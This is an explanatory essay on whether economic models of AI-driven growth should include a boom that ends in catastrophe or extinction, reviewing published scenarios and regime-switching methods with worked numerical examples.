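# Should models of AI-driven growth include a boom that ends in sudden catastrophe?

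## What would it mean to model an AI boom that ends in catastrophe?

Economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe how output, wages and living standards might change as machines take over work that people now do. Some yield small gains and others very fast growth, but most assume that people survive to benefit. In a different kind of model, the economy booms and then collapses at a date nobody knows in advance.

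Many people who worry about AI safety believe both that AI will advance fast enough to transform the world and that this advance carries a real chance of human extinction, as the newsletter Slow Boring summarizes their position. Economists have spent more time on the growth than on the danger. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the growth economist Charles Jones described the catastrophic side of AI as very important but less discussed.

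### Growth, regimes and switches

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces over some period, usually a year. GDP per head, which is GDP divided by the number of people, is a rough gauge of living standards. The growth rate is the percentage by which either figure rises each year. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate matter. An economy doubles in about 37 years at 1.9 percent a year, in five years at 15 percent, and in less than three at 30 percent.

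Growth rates like the last two usually come up in discussions of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work and has effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The comparison is useful because the industrial revolution changed how the economy grew as well as its size. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) quotes a passage saying that for nearly all of human history, almost everyone lived on the modern equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Then, about two centuries ago, incomes in the West began to rise by about three quarters of a percent a year, and the rest of the world followed.

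Economists would call the long stagnation and the growth that followed it two regimes. A regime is a state of the economy, such as normal growth, boom or collapse, with its own rules for how the economy changes over time. A regime switch is a move from one regime to another at a date that the model treats as random. Random here means only that the modeller can't predict the date, so a catastrophe may still have definite causes.

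Modellers represent the unknown date of a catastrophe with a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate determines the survival probability, which is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by a given date. A small annual hazard can add up to a large risk over a long period. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is about 90 percent over ten years and about 60 percent over fifty.

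An absorbing state, such as extinction, is a regime that the model can enter but never leave.

### The Dallas Fed chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr published a chart that compares several of these possibilities in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. Both work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, though the views are their own. They plotted US GDP per head from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 in four ways.

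An orange line continues the historical growth trend of about 1.9 percent a year, which held through two world wars and the Great Depression. A green line adds a boost from AI of 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, the low end of Goldman Sachs economists' range of 0.3 to 3.0 points. John Thornhill's Financial Times column *Who's right about AI* gives the resulting growth rate as 2.1 percent rather than 2.2, probably because of rounding. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts the boost at roughly $2,900 per person a year by 2050.

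The other two lines depict a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable change. In the benign version, drawn in red, machines can produce everything and scarcity ends. In the purple version, the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out.

These two lines are alternatives. Jim Reid, head of macro and thematic research at Deutsche Bank, read them that way. Fortune (2026) reported that he summarized the chart as a modest gain, skyrocketing productivity or extinction. It is less clear whether the extinction line climbs before it falls. Wynne and Derr's wording leaves room for a boom, since in their account machines first overtake human intelligence and extinction follows "eventually". But descriptions of the chart don't mention a climb. Sean Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, has the lines parting right after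 2027, with extinction "plunging straight to zero", and Moneywise also describes a line that collapses to zero. If those descriptions are accurate, the chart shows a boom and a catastrophe only as separate outcomes. A boom that ends in catastrophe would follow the red line for some years and then drop to zero.

Richey, a political scientist, objects to the whole exercise because neither singularity line comes from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. That is a fair description of the chart, and Wynne and Derr themselves label both lines hypothetical and see little evidence for giving either much weight. His objection does not settle how likely the events are, but it shows that a model would have to add two rules to the sketch, one for when the switch comes and one for what happens afterwards.

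### What counts as a collapse

Reid also noted that the chart leaves out a possible future in which AI turns out to be "a damp squib", a phrase quoted by Moneywise, with negligible productivity gains and a bubble that bursts or slowly deflates. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised a similar possibility in a speech on November 16, 2026. His scenarios included faster growth with broadly shared gains, higher unemployment, and a slowdown if investment returns disappoint, according to The Straits Times' *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*.

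Such a bust is a financial event, though people may well call it a collapse. Share prices fall, firms fail and some workers lose their jobs, while the population and most of its productive capacity remain. The causes usually differ too. Reid's bust happens because AI achieves too little, whereas the catastrophes that worry safety researchers come from AI that achieves a great deal. Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a fictional look back from the near future, is an exception. It describes an economy that declines because AI exceeds expectations and displaces the workers whose spending kept it going. Evidence that AI shares are overpriced is therefore poor evidence for or against extinction.

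A catastrophe is a sudden, very large loss of human life or living standards. It may be recoverable. An engineered pandemic or a long failure of power and food supplies, for example, could kill a great many people but leave survivors able to rebuild. Warsh raised milder risks of this kind in his speech, saying that AI "empowers all, including bad actors" and that Fed staff were thinking especially about critical infrastructure (Pringle 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). An attack on that infrastructure would be a catastrophe only if the losses were very large.

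Other losses are permanent. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but never being able to regain control of their future. A regime-switching model can represent such a catastrophe as an absorbing state, which the model never leaves once it enters, whereas the regime that follows a recoverable disaster has an exit back to growth.

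Whether growth models need a sudden switch from boom to catastrophe is a question about recoverable disasters and permanent losses. A stock-market crash or a recession alone does not count as a catastrophe here, however painful, and economists already have many tools for studying both.

### Four shapes of path

Leaving busts aside, an AI boom could follow four broad paths. The table gives an invented example of each, with consumption per living person set at 100 in the year transformative AI arrives. Growth during the boom is 15 percent a year, the rate that GDP growth reaches in the most extreme scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute. In the recoverable collapse, consumption per survivor falls by 60 percent, then grows by 5 percent a year.

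| Path | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom without collapse | 100 | 405 | 465 | 1,637 |
| Collapse on arrival | 100 | no people | no people | no people |
| Boom, then permanent collapse | 100 | 405 | no people | no people |
| Boom, then collapse and recovery | 100 | 405 | 162 | 251 |

A boom without collapse is the red line of the Dallas chart, and it is what people usually picture when they talk about explosive growth. Collapse on arrival corresponds to the purple line as Richey describes it. It fits a belief that the danger is a one-off risk when the technology arrives, with none afterwards. On this view, humanity is safe if the first very capable systems don't kill everyone, so a model doesn't need a hazard rate that runs on for decades.

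O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) have modelled a boom that ends in permanent collapse. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they turned five published views of AI into paths for world GDP per head. For extinction, they drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He expects growth to hold at 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In their version, the world economy follows a growth scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh until 2030, then drops to zero in 2031.

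The boom on that path is small. Growth in the underlying scenario rises linearly from about 2 percent a year to 18 percent in 2045, so by 2030 it has reached only 5 or 6 percent, and the average person is roughly a tenth richer than under the old trend. The collapse also has a fixed date. O'Neill and colleagues had to choose a year to draw the path, and nothing in their method makes 2031 more likely than 2029 or 2050. A regime-switching model would replace the chosen year with a hazard rate, producing a family of paths. The boom would last two years on some paths and forty on others, and on some the collapse would never come.

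There are fewer illustrations of collapse followed by recovery. The closest, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), is not about AI. It offers several guesses about what might happen as the accelerating growth of population and output nears the date at which the trend would become infinite. One is a severe recession as the Earth's resources run out. Another is a period of consolidation, after which accelerated growth resumes and heads for a new singularity, probably centuries later. In the table, the survivors of the recoverable collapse are still better off in year 11 than anyone was in year 0. That result depends on the chosen numbers, but after a very large boom, consumption per survivor can fall a long way and still exceed its starting level. It also does not measure how many people died.

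### Why GDP is the wrong thing to plot

That problem becomes much worse when the plotted quantity is GDP. Thornhill joked that GDP goes to zero when a central bank models human extinction, which would be true if the machines stopped too. But in several of the feared outcomes, AI systems would keep running after displacing humanity, and they might go on mining, generating power and building more machines. Valued at the old prices, that output would make GDP high even though everyone was dead. One could reply that GDP has no meaning without people, because prices depend on human buyers, but then it would not show the deaths either.

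Output can also rise without a matching rise in human welfare while everybody is still alive. Citrini Research uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Its example is a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but generates none of their spending in shops. A boom in which most of the new output goes into data centres and robots would partly fit this description from the start.

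GDP per head has its own defect because it is a ratio. If half the population died and machines kept total output constant, GDP per head would double. It would keep rising as the number of survivors fell, and would be undefined if nobody survived. Charts that show it dropping to zero at extinction therefore follow a reasonable convention rather than the result of the calculation.

Human consumption and human survival are better variables. Consumption covers the goods and services that people use and excludes output reinvested in the machines. Survival has to be a separate variable because consumption per head, like GDP per head, can rise when people die and leave more for the survivors. People who were well fed but permanently powerless would still score well on both variables, although many philosophers would call their situation an existential catastrophe.

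### Scenarios, forecasts and averages

A path on a chart may be a forecast or a scenario. A scenario is worked out from stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached. Pringle quotes Warsh as saying in his November speech that the Fed staff's work consisted of "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Warsh thought the outcome that proves most accurate was probably not among them. The five paths of O'Neill and colleagues are also scenarios, with no probabilities attached.

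A forecast goes further than a scenario because it commits its author to what will happen, or to how likely it is. Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. Wynne and Derr offered their modest boost as a "more reasonable scenario", but Thornhill described it in a column as their "central forecast". A conditional forecast falls between the two. It is a forecast of what would happen if some condition were met, such as how fast output would grow if transformative AI arrived by 2030. Someone can make such a forecast with confidence while thinking the condition is improbable.

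A probability-weighted average of scenarios can hide a catastrophe at the end of a boom. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that consumption triples over 25 years and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, which counts as zero consumption. Average consumption after 25 years is then 2.7 times today's level, which on a chart would look like steady growth of about 4 percent a year, compared with 4.5 percent for the boom alone. The 10 percent chance of extinction lowers the growth rate by only about half a percentage point, and the averaged path occurs in neither future. Reporting two numbers separately avoids both problems: a 90 percent chance that humanity survives the 25 years, and three times today's consumption if it does.

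## What do current AI growth scenarios say about catastrophe, and why do most leave it out?

Most published scenarios for AI and growth estimate people's wealth if they survive, but not the probability that they will survive. Four economic models are typical.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, follows the US economy to 2030. The 15 percent growth rate in the table of booms and collapses above comes from its extreme path. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US policy research organization RAND, compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that lets it work alone. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as the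 ability to perform every task humans can. *GATE* (2025), built by the research group Epoch AI, is a simulator in which users choose their own assumptions.

| Model | Growth in its fast case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | 15 percent a year by 2030 | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |
| Sytsma | 5.8 percent a year on average, 2025–2045 | Growth is slightly slower with autonomous AI than without it, in 2 percent of simulations |
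| Korinek and Suh | About ten times the usual rate | Wages collapse |
| *GATE* | Depends on the user's settings | AI automates less than investors hoped, or displaced workers never work again |

AI can't kill anyone in these models, because the modellers decide the number of workers in advance. Sytsma takes it from a US population projection, in which growth slows from 0.7 percent a year in 2025 to 0.5 percent in 2045, and he uses the same path for both of his economies. Labour grows at a fixed rate in GATE, Korinek and Suh hold it constant, and Korinek and colleagues also treat it as given. Growth economists routinely make this simplification, and it is usually harmless, but here it rules out a deadly catastrophe by assumption.

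### What happens in the models

In the Anthropic Institute model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs). Productivity rises, and displaced workers spend time looking for jobs in other occupations. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI on the modest path, 8.3 percent higher on the substantial path and 32 percent higher on the extreme path. On the extreme path, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers fit the substantial path.

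They say none of this is a prediction, and they "attach no probabilities" to the scenarios. They list catastrophic risks first among the forces the model omits, ahead of politics, business cycles and financial disruption. They add that all of these could matter on any of the three paths, including the modest one. The disclaimer on the public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, repeats the point.

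The two economies in the RAND study are called Tool World and Agent World. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace people entirely, and firms can make more of them by buying more computers. Output in Agent World follows the equation

Y = K^α × [A × (H + ωN)]^(1−α)

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. In Tool World N is zero, so the growth of the human population limits the growth of the economy. In Agent World N can grow much faster than any population, and the agents also do research, which raises A.

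Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and its GDP in 2045 was about 3.6 times as large. The median growth gap was smaller, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. All of these results assume that people have solved how to keep AI safe and under control. Sytsma says his model has "no notion of AI misbehavior or catastrophe".

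Korinek and Suh come closer to a model with regimes, because their economy has two states with different rules. In the first, labour is scarce relative to capital and wages stay high. In the second, which begins once an index of automation passes a threshold, an extra worker is interchangeable with an extra machine, and wages fall to what the machine earns. The collapse is in wages, and its date isn't random because the index grows at a steady rate.

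Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2 percent a year, according to Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), and wages keep rising. In two others, AI reaches full automation within 20 years or within five, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but they recover once investment catches up. This resembles a recoverable catastrophe, but in wages rather than human lives. In an extension of the model, machines also do research and output can become infinite at a finite date, though the chart of that case stops shortly before then.

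In their literature review, Korinek and Suh call existential risk a crucial concept in discussions of AGI. But they don't list it among their suggested next steps, which include labour adjustment costs, inequality and the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

GATE is the most surprising case, because it already has a way to weight different futures by probability. In the basic model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize a typical household's discounted consumption. Users can also choose to make the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. They supply several curves relating computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, with a probability for each. The curves agree at first, but only one reaches full automation and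 the rest level off below it. As evidence comes in, the planner drops the curves that no longer fit and rescales the remaining probabilities.

All the curves in *GATE* describe how much AI can do, so the worst outcome the planner can anticipate is that AI will disappoint. A planner worried about this invests less, or later, to avoid wasting money. Jim Reid noted that the Dallas Fed chart doesn't include an outcome in which AI disappoints. Epoch AI's long discussion of *GATE*'s limitations covers data shortages, competition between firms, job searches and much else, but not catastrophe.

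Unlike most growth scenarios, AI 2027, a narrative that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has an ending in which the boom leads to human extinction. It also has a second ending without extinction. A narrative can describe what causes the catastrophe, which a line on a chart can't, but it has to fix the date, as the extinction path of O'Neill and colleagues does. Korinek and colleagues cite AI 2027 among the benchmarks for their extreme path, alongside GATE and Korinek and Suh. They use it as an example of fast growth, and their own path stops in 2030 with no extinction.

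### Reasons the authors give

Korinek and colleagues say that their framework isolates a few key forces and leaves out many others. That is a good reason to leave out catastrophe if the question is how automation affects wages and employment. Someone designing unemployment insurance needs to know how many office workers might lose their jobs. A risk of extinction would not change that estimate, and the insurance is useful only if people survive.

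Sytsma gives two more specific reasons. He wants an upper bound on what society could gain from autonomous AI, and he regards the economics of growth and the problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) as separate questions that are easier to assess one at a time. Both reasons are sound for his purpose. It makes sense to assume that unrestricted AI works perfectly when estimating the most a country could lose by restricting it. Sytsma acknowledges that the resulting estimate is larger than the gain a policymaker should expect, and that even a small probability of catastrophic failure could make it rational to hold AI back.

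Growth scenarios also leave out catastrophe because economists study growth and safety separately. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek describes an agenda he wrote with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson that treats economic growth and AI safety as separate topics. He ends by calling work on aligning AI with human values one of the highest research priorities. Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic Institute paper, has also written separately on growth and existential risk. These economists separate the topics within their own work, so ignorance of the danger can't explain why they left it out. Dividing the work is sensible as long as someone later combines the results, because the 3.8 points alone don't account for the risk of catastrophe.

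### Reasons a reader has to infer

Modelers mostly explain their end dates with reasons unrelated to catastrophe, though short horizons are an obvious possible explanation for leaving it out. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model has no rapid progress in robotics. Sytsma stops at 2045 partly to avoid extreme extrapolation and speculation about the years after 2050, which is a more relevant reason but still not about catastrophe.

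The shorter a scenario's horizon, the stronger the case for leaving catastrophe out. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent over four years and 18 percent over twenty. Leaving out a 4 percent chance makes little difference to a study of jobs in 2030, but an 18 percent chance is hard to ignore when comparing two AI policies. The hazard may also differ between scenarios. Anthropic writes that its extreme scenario would likely require recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. Many safety researchers see that process as a major source of danger, so a short horizon is a weaker reason to leave catastrophe out of the extreme scenario than out of the modest one.

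Another possible reason is that growth models are easier to solve when the path is smooth. Epoch AI gives a version of this reason for leaving a different possibility out of *GATE*, that AI speeds up technological progress throughout the economy. Growth could then become hyperbolic, meaning that it would keep accelerating towards infinity, and the household's best plan would be hard to compute. Adding a sudden catastrophe needn't cause the same difficulty, because a constant risk of extinction acts much like a higher discount rate, and GATE already has a discount rate. A risk that depends on how much AI the planner builds would be harder to add.

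Economists also have no past human extinctions from which to estimate a frequency. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian assistant minister, makes this point in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, he notes, so insurers can price fire cover. Estimates of extinction risk have to rely on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. Leigh adds that economists are uncomfortable with rare, enormous events, especially when the probabilities are uncertain.

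That is a reason to avoid a precise number, but it can't fully explain the omission. The scenarios include many quantities that nobody has observed. Sytsma labels several of his inputs "pure speculation", including the earliest year in which AI could start replicating itself, which he places between 2026 and 2030, and how strongly the number of agents responds to cheaper computing. He handles them by choosing wide ranges and running the model many times. He could have treated the probability of a catastrophe the same way, but he had other reasons not to.

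How bad a catastrophe looks in a model also depends on which outcome is measured. Sytsma uses GDP growth as his main measure of welfare, and the other models track consumption, wages, employment or income shares, all of which describe people who are still alive. Adding extinction to such a model would not by itself capture how bad it is. Sytsma compares his two worlds by adding up the discounted value of each one's output from 2025 to 2045. If everyone died in 2040, that total would lose only its last five years, so extinction would look like a moderately bad result.

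Finally, economists may not want to publish a probability of doom. None of the authors gives this as a reason, and the nearest evidence is Leigh's general remark about discomfort with uncertain probabilities. Anthropic sells AI, so a sceptical reader might suspect that it would rather not print such a number beside a growth chart. But Korinek and colleagues put catastrophic risks first in their list of omissions and give no probability for any other path either, and both facts count against that suspicion. Reluctance to publish a number would not justify leaving out the path itself, since O'Neill and colleagues drew extinction without saying how likely it was.

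### Where the omission changes the answer

Leaving out catastrophe becomes a problem when people use these models to judge whether to speed up AI, slow it down or restrict it. Users of *GATE* can imitate regulation by capping the size of training runs, the huge computations that produce new AI models. In the basic version, the planner has already found the path that gives the household the most valuable stream of consumption, so a cap can only leave the household as well off or make it worse off. The result would be the same for a cap that prevented a catastrophe, because the model doesn't include that benefit.

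Korinek and Suh's analysis of slower automation has a similar problem. They find that a government could keep wages growing by holding automation back, but that the economy would lose almost all of its potential output in the long run. They count higher wages as the only benefit. Delay might look more worthwhile if it also gave researchers time to make AI safer, at least for the first few years, when the lost output is small.

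Sytsma is the only one of these modellers who tries to account for the omitted danger. He asks how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth. The answer depends on relative risk aversion (θ), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Safety would have to be worth 2.8 times current annual GDP if θ is 0.5, but only 1.2 times if θ is 10. The required value is lower for more cautious planners because they give more weight to the runs in which Agent World grows slowly. No run includes a catastrophe, so the difference doesn't reflect caution about one.

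Sytsma considers this a low bar, and a rough calculation supports him. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a round figure not far from those US agencies use, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, or more than 100 times annual US GDP. Agent World would then lose its advantage if it raised the risk of extinction by about 1 percentage point for the most cautious planner and 2.5 points for the least cautious. When Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045, the required value of safety rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP, or an added risk of roughly 2 to 7 points. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations, and including them would lower these thresholds.

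A model can help assess the risk of catastrophe without including one. The break-even method narrows the question of whether AI is too dangerous to whether the added risk is above or below a few percent. It doesn't show when the danger would come or whether a slower boom would reduce it. Sytsma's estimate of the value of speed illustrates this limitation. In his median case, having AI agents become able to replicate themselves a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of annual GDP. He warns that this figure leaves out any damage that haste might do to safety, which is the main objection to haste.

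Leaving out catastrophe also matters for stress tests, the use that Korinek recommends for scenarios. In the NBER summary, he argues that governments and firms should look for strategies that work reasonably well across several possible futures, and not bet on one prediction. That is good advice, but it only tests a strategy against the futures in the set. The Anthropic Institute's three paths can be used to test whether a tax system would cope with a smaller labour share, but not whether a plan for rapid deployment is reckless, because none of them includes a catastrophe.

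### Leigh's case for counting survival

Leigh wants economists to ask one more question about any powerful new technology: what does it do to the hazard rate? A country that doubled its GDP and its risk of extinction together, he argues, would have made a much worse bargain than its national accounts suggest. He proposes to measure welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

which adds up the value of consumption, u(c_t), over all future dates. The term e^(−ρt) discounts later dates at the rate ρ, and E means that the result is an average over everything that might happen. The new part is S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a depression or a war, c_t falls and later recovers. In an extinction, S_t goes to zero and stays there, so that all later consumption drops out of the sum. This fixes the problem of the disaster that costs only five years of output, provided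 that the sum runs far enough into the future.

Leigh also explains why the hazard might rise during a boom. He divides technology into dangerous capability, such as more autonomous AI, and defensive capacity, such as safety testing and tools for understanding what AI systems are doing. Extinction becomes more likely as capability grows and less likely as defence grows. He expects markets to produce too little defence because firms keep much of the profit from capability, while the benefits of defence go largely to others, including people not yet born.

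Leigh's complaint that economists have largely neglected extinction needs some qualification. He cites several who have modelled growth and existential risk together, including Jones, and says that the literature is beginning to move towards his view. The neglect is clearer in the scenarios that companies and policy institutes offer to the public, though some of the people involved share his concern. Anthropic credits Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, with providing direction for its scenario explorer, which leaves out catastrophic risks. Clark praised Leigh's lecture in his newsletter, Import AI, and wished there were thousands more politicians like Leigh.

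The harder objection is that Leigh can't supply a number his formula requires. He worries that the estimated risk may be too low, but sparse evidence could just as easily make it too high. He replies that uncertainty should increase the weight on prevention, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. That is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't determine how much growth to give up for them. To work that out, a modeller has to specify how quickly the hazard rises with capability and how far spending on defence can reduce it.

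## How does a model with a boom and a collapse work?

A model with only three regimes and two probabilities can represent both a boom and a collapse. Output grows 2 percent a year in the normal regime and 15 percent in the boom. It falls to zero in the catastrophe and stays there, because the model includes only output that people can use.

Two percent is roughly the rate at which rich countries have grown since the industrial revolution. The 15 percent rate is an assumption, though theory allows for a jump of that size. If machines could do all the work, as in Sytsma's Agent World, a shortage of labour would no longer hold growth back, and only land and other natural resources would be scarce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes one model in which growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to whatever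 the economy can't build more of. Full automation cuts that share from 67 percent to 5 percent, so growth rises about thirteenfold, from 2 percent a year to 27 percent, which is a little under twice the rate of the boom here.

### Three regimes and two switches

The table shows the chance of each regime next year, given this year's regime. The 5 percent and 2 percent figures are invented for illustration.

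| This year | Normal next year | Boom next year | Catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Boom | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros are assumptions too. They mean that a normal economy can't go straight to catastrophe, which leaves out asteroids and nuclear war, and that a boom can't return to normal growth. The 100 percent in the last row makes catastrophe an absorbing state, which the economy never leaves once it enters.

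To simulate the model, a computer starts in the normal regime and draws a random number for each year. If the draw falls in the lowest 5 percent, the boom begins. From then on, a draw in the lowest 2 percent ends it. The computer repeats this thousands of times and counts where the paths end up. A model this small doesn't need a simulation, because a few lines of algebra give the same answer:

| Years from the start | Still normal | In the boom | Catastrophe |
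|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 25 | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| 50 | 8% | 48% | 44% |

After 25 years, expected output (the probability-weighted average of all the paths) is 7.5 times its starting level, while the median is only 2.4 times. A few paths on which the boom began early account for most of the difference.

### An economy already in the boom

The effect of the second switch is easier to see in an economy that has just entered the boom. If people survive for t years, output is 1.15^t times its starting level. The chance that they survive that long is 0.98^t, so expected output is 1.15^t × 0.98^t times its starting level.

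| Years into the boom | Output if people survive | Chance of survival | Expected output | Median output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 82% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 16.4 | 67% | 10.9 | 16.4 |
| 35 | 133 | 49% | 66 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,084 | 36% | 395 | 0 |

Many economists would write the same model in continuous time, so that the catastrophe can come on any day and not only at the turn of the year. Suppose the hazard rate is m per year, and divide each year into n short intervals with a chance of m/n in each. The chance of getting through t years is then (1 − m/n)^(nt). As the intervals shrink, this approaches

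S(t) = exp(−mt)

which is the survival probability. With m at 0.02, survival after 20 years is again 67 percent. The average boom lasts 1/m, or 50 years, but half of all booms end within about 35, because a few very long ones pull up the average. A constant hazard also has no memory. An economy that has come through 30 years of boom is in as much danger in the next year as it was in the first.

Expected output grows by 12.7 percent a year forever, since 1.15 × 0.98 is 1.127. The paths on which people survive become rarer by 2 percent a year, but output on them grows by 15 percent, so the average keeps rising. It does so even though, from year 35, everyone is more likely to be dead than not, and after 200 years the chance that anyone is alive is below 2 percent.

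Even if the hazard were as high as 10 percent a year, which would give humanity a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 years, expected output would grow by 3.5 percent a year, faster than in the normal regime. Anyone who ranked the two economies by expected output would therefore choose the one in which humanity would probably die out.

Results from a model with a switch should therefore include percentiles as well as the survival probability. The 10th percentile, the level that output has a 10 percent chance of falling below, reaches zero in year 6. But percentiles can jump suddenly in a model this simple, because only two outcomes are possible at any date. The median falls from 116 times the starting level in year 34 to zero in year 35, although the survival probability drops by only one percentage point. Percentiles are more useful when growth itself varies from path to path.

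### If output halves instead

Suppose the switch still has a 2 percent chance of happening each year but cuts output in half. The modeller has to decide what happens next. The boom might resume at once, with the same chance of another collapse each year. Or the survivors' output might go back to growing by 2 percent a year, with no further boom or collapse.

| What the switch does | Expected output, year 20 | Median, year 20 | Expected output, year 50 | Median, year 50 |
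|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls to zero for good | 10.9 | 16.4 | 395 | 0 |
| Output halves, then the boom resumes | 13.0 | 16.4 | 614 | 471 |
| Output halves, then grows by 2 percent a year | 11.8 | 16.4 | 431 | 78 |

When the boom resumes, a collapse that halves the economy erases about six years of growth. That is a terrible setback, but it would look small on a chart covering half a century. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, the same halving would erase about 36 years of growth. When slow growth follows the collapse, the median in year 50 is only a sixth of what it is when the boom resumes, so how the economy grows after the collapse can matter more than the size of the fall.

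Averages distinguish poorly between these futures. In year 20, replacing extinction with a halving and slow growth raises expected output only from 10.9 to 11.8 and does not change the median. A model that allows for both kinds of catastrophe needs a separate probability for each.

### Where the tools come from

Economists have used the parts of this model for decades. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) treats changes of regime as a Markov process, in which the probability of each regime next period depends only on the current regime. The table of yearly probabilities above describes such a process. In Hamilton's model, economists can't observe the regime directly and have to infer it from data such as growth figures.

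An economist can infer whether a boom has begun by comparing how likely the latest growth figure is under each regime. Suppose growth varies around each regime's average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The economist knows the economy was normal last year, so the chance that a boom has begun is 5 percent. Growth then comes in at 10 percent, which is 8 points above the normal average but only 5 below the boom average. That figure is nearly nine times as likely in a boom as in normal times, so the economist's probability of a boom rises to 31 percent. A second year of 10 percent growth raises it to 82 percent.

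Hamilton applied the method to US output after the Second World War and found repeated switches between positive and negative growth. A typical recession permanently lowered output by 3 percent. Growth then recovered from that lower level, as in the version above where output halves and the boom resumes.

Hamilton's regimes usually end and can recur. A later survey, *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton 2005), shows that a permanent change is the special case in which the chance of staying in the new regime is 100 percent. Hamilton thinks a lower figure is often more natural, because recessions and financial crises end and governments can reverse their policies. Extinction is permanent, so for that regime the figure is 100 percent.

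Hamilton warns that economists often see too few switches between regimes to estimate in detail what drives them, and that most applications therefore use constant probabilities and only two or three regimes. Nobody has any data on switches into extinction. Growth figures from the boom wouldn't help much either, since output in the three-regime model grows by 15 percent a year whether the hazard is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Hamilton's method could detect that a boom had begun, but the 2 percent hazard would have to come from another source. The model would also need a more flexible form if the hazard depended on growth. Song and Woźniak (2021), in *Markov Switching*, describe versions in which the regime responds to shocks in the economy.

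Financial economists developed a second set of tools to explain why shares had earned so much more than safe government bills. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, proposed that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a rare crash, even if none had happened in the period economists studied. His model has two ordinary states, in which consumption grows a little faster or slower than average, and a crash state. From either ordinary state, the economy has a small chance of entering a crash, which lasts a year. It then returns to one of the two ordinary states with equal probability.

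In one version of the model, output halves in the crash. Growth returns to normal the next year, but consumption needs 38 years of average growth to regain its old level. The economy always leaves Rietz's crash state, and he noted that letting the state last longer would produce extended slumps.

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, simplified the crash into a single jump:

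log A(t+1) = log A(t) + γ + u + v

Here A is output, γ is trend growth and u is ordinary year-to-year noise. The last term, v, is zero in most years. In a disaster it equals log(1 − b), where b is the fraction of output lost. Barro treats a six-year war as one fall in output, arguing that the fall's total size matters more than its length. He uses twentieth-century history to estimate a 1.7 percent chance of disaster each year and an average fall of 29 percent. A jump like this is nearly the same as a one-year crash regime. A model needs explicit regimes when the economy follows different rules for some time after the switch.

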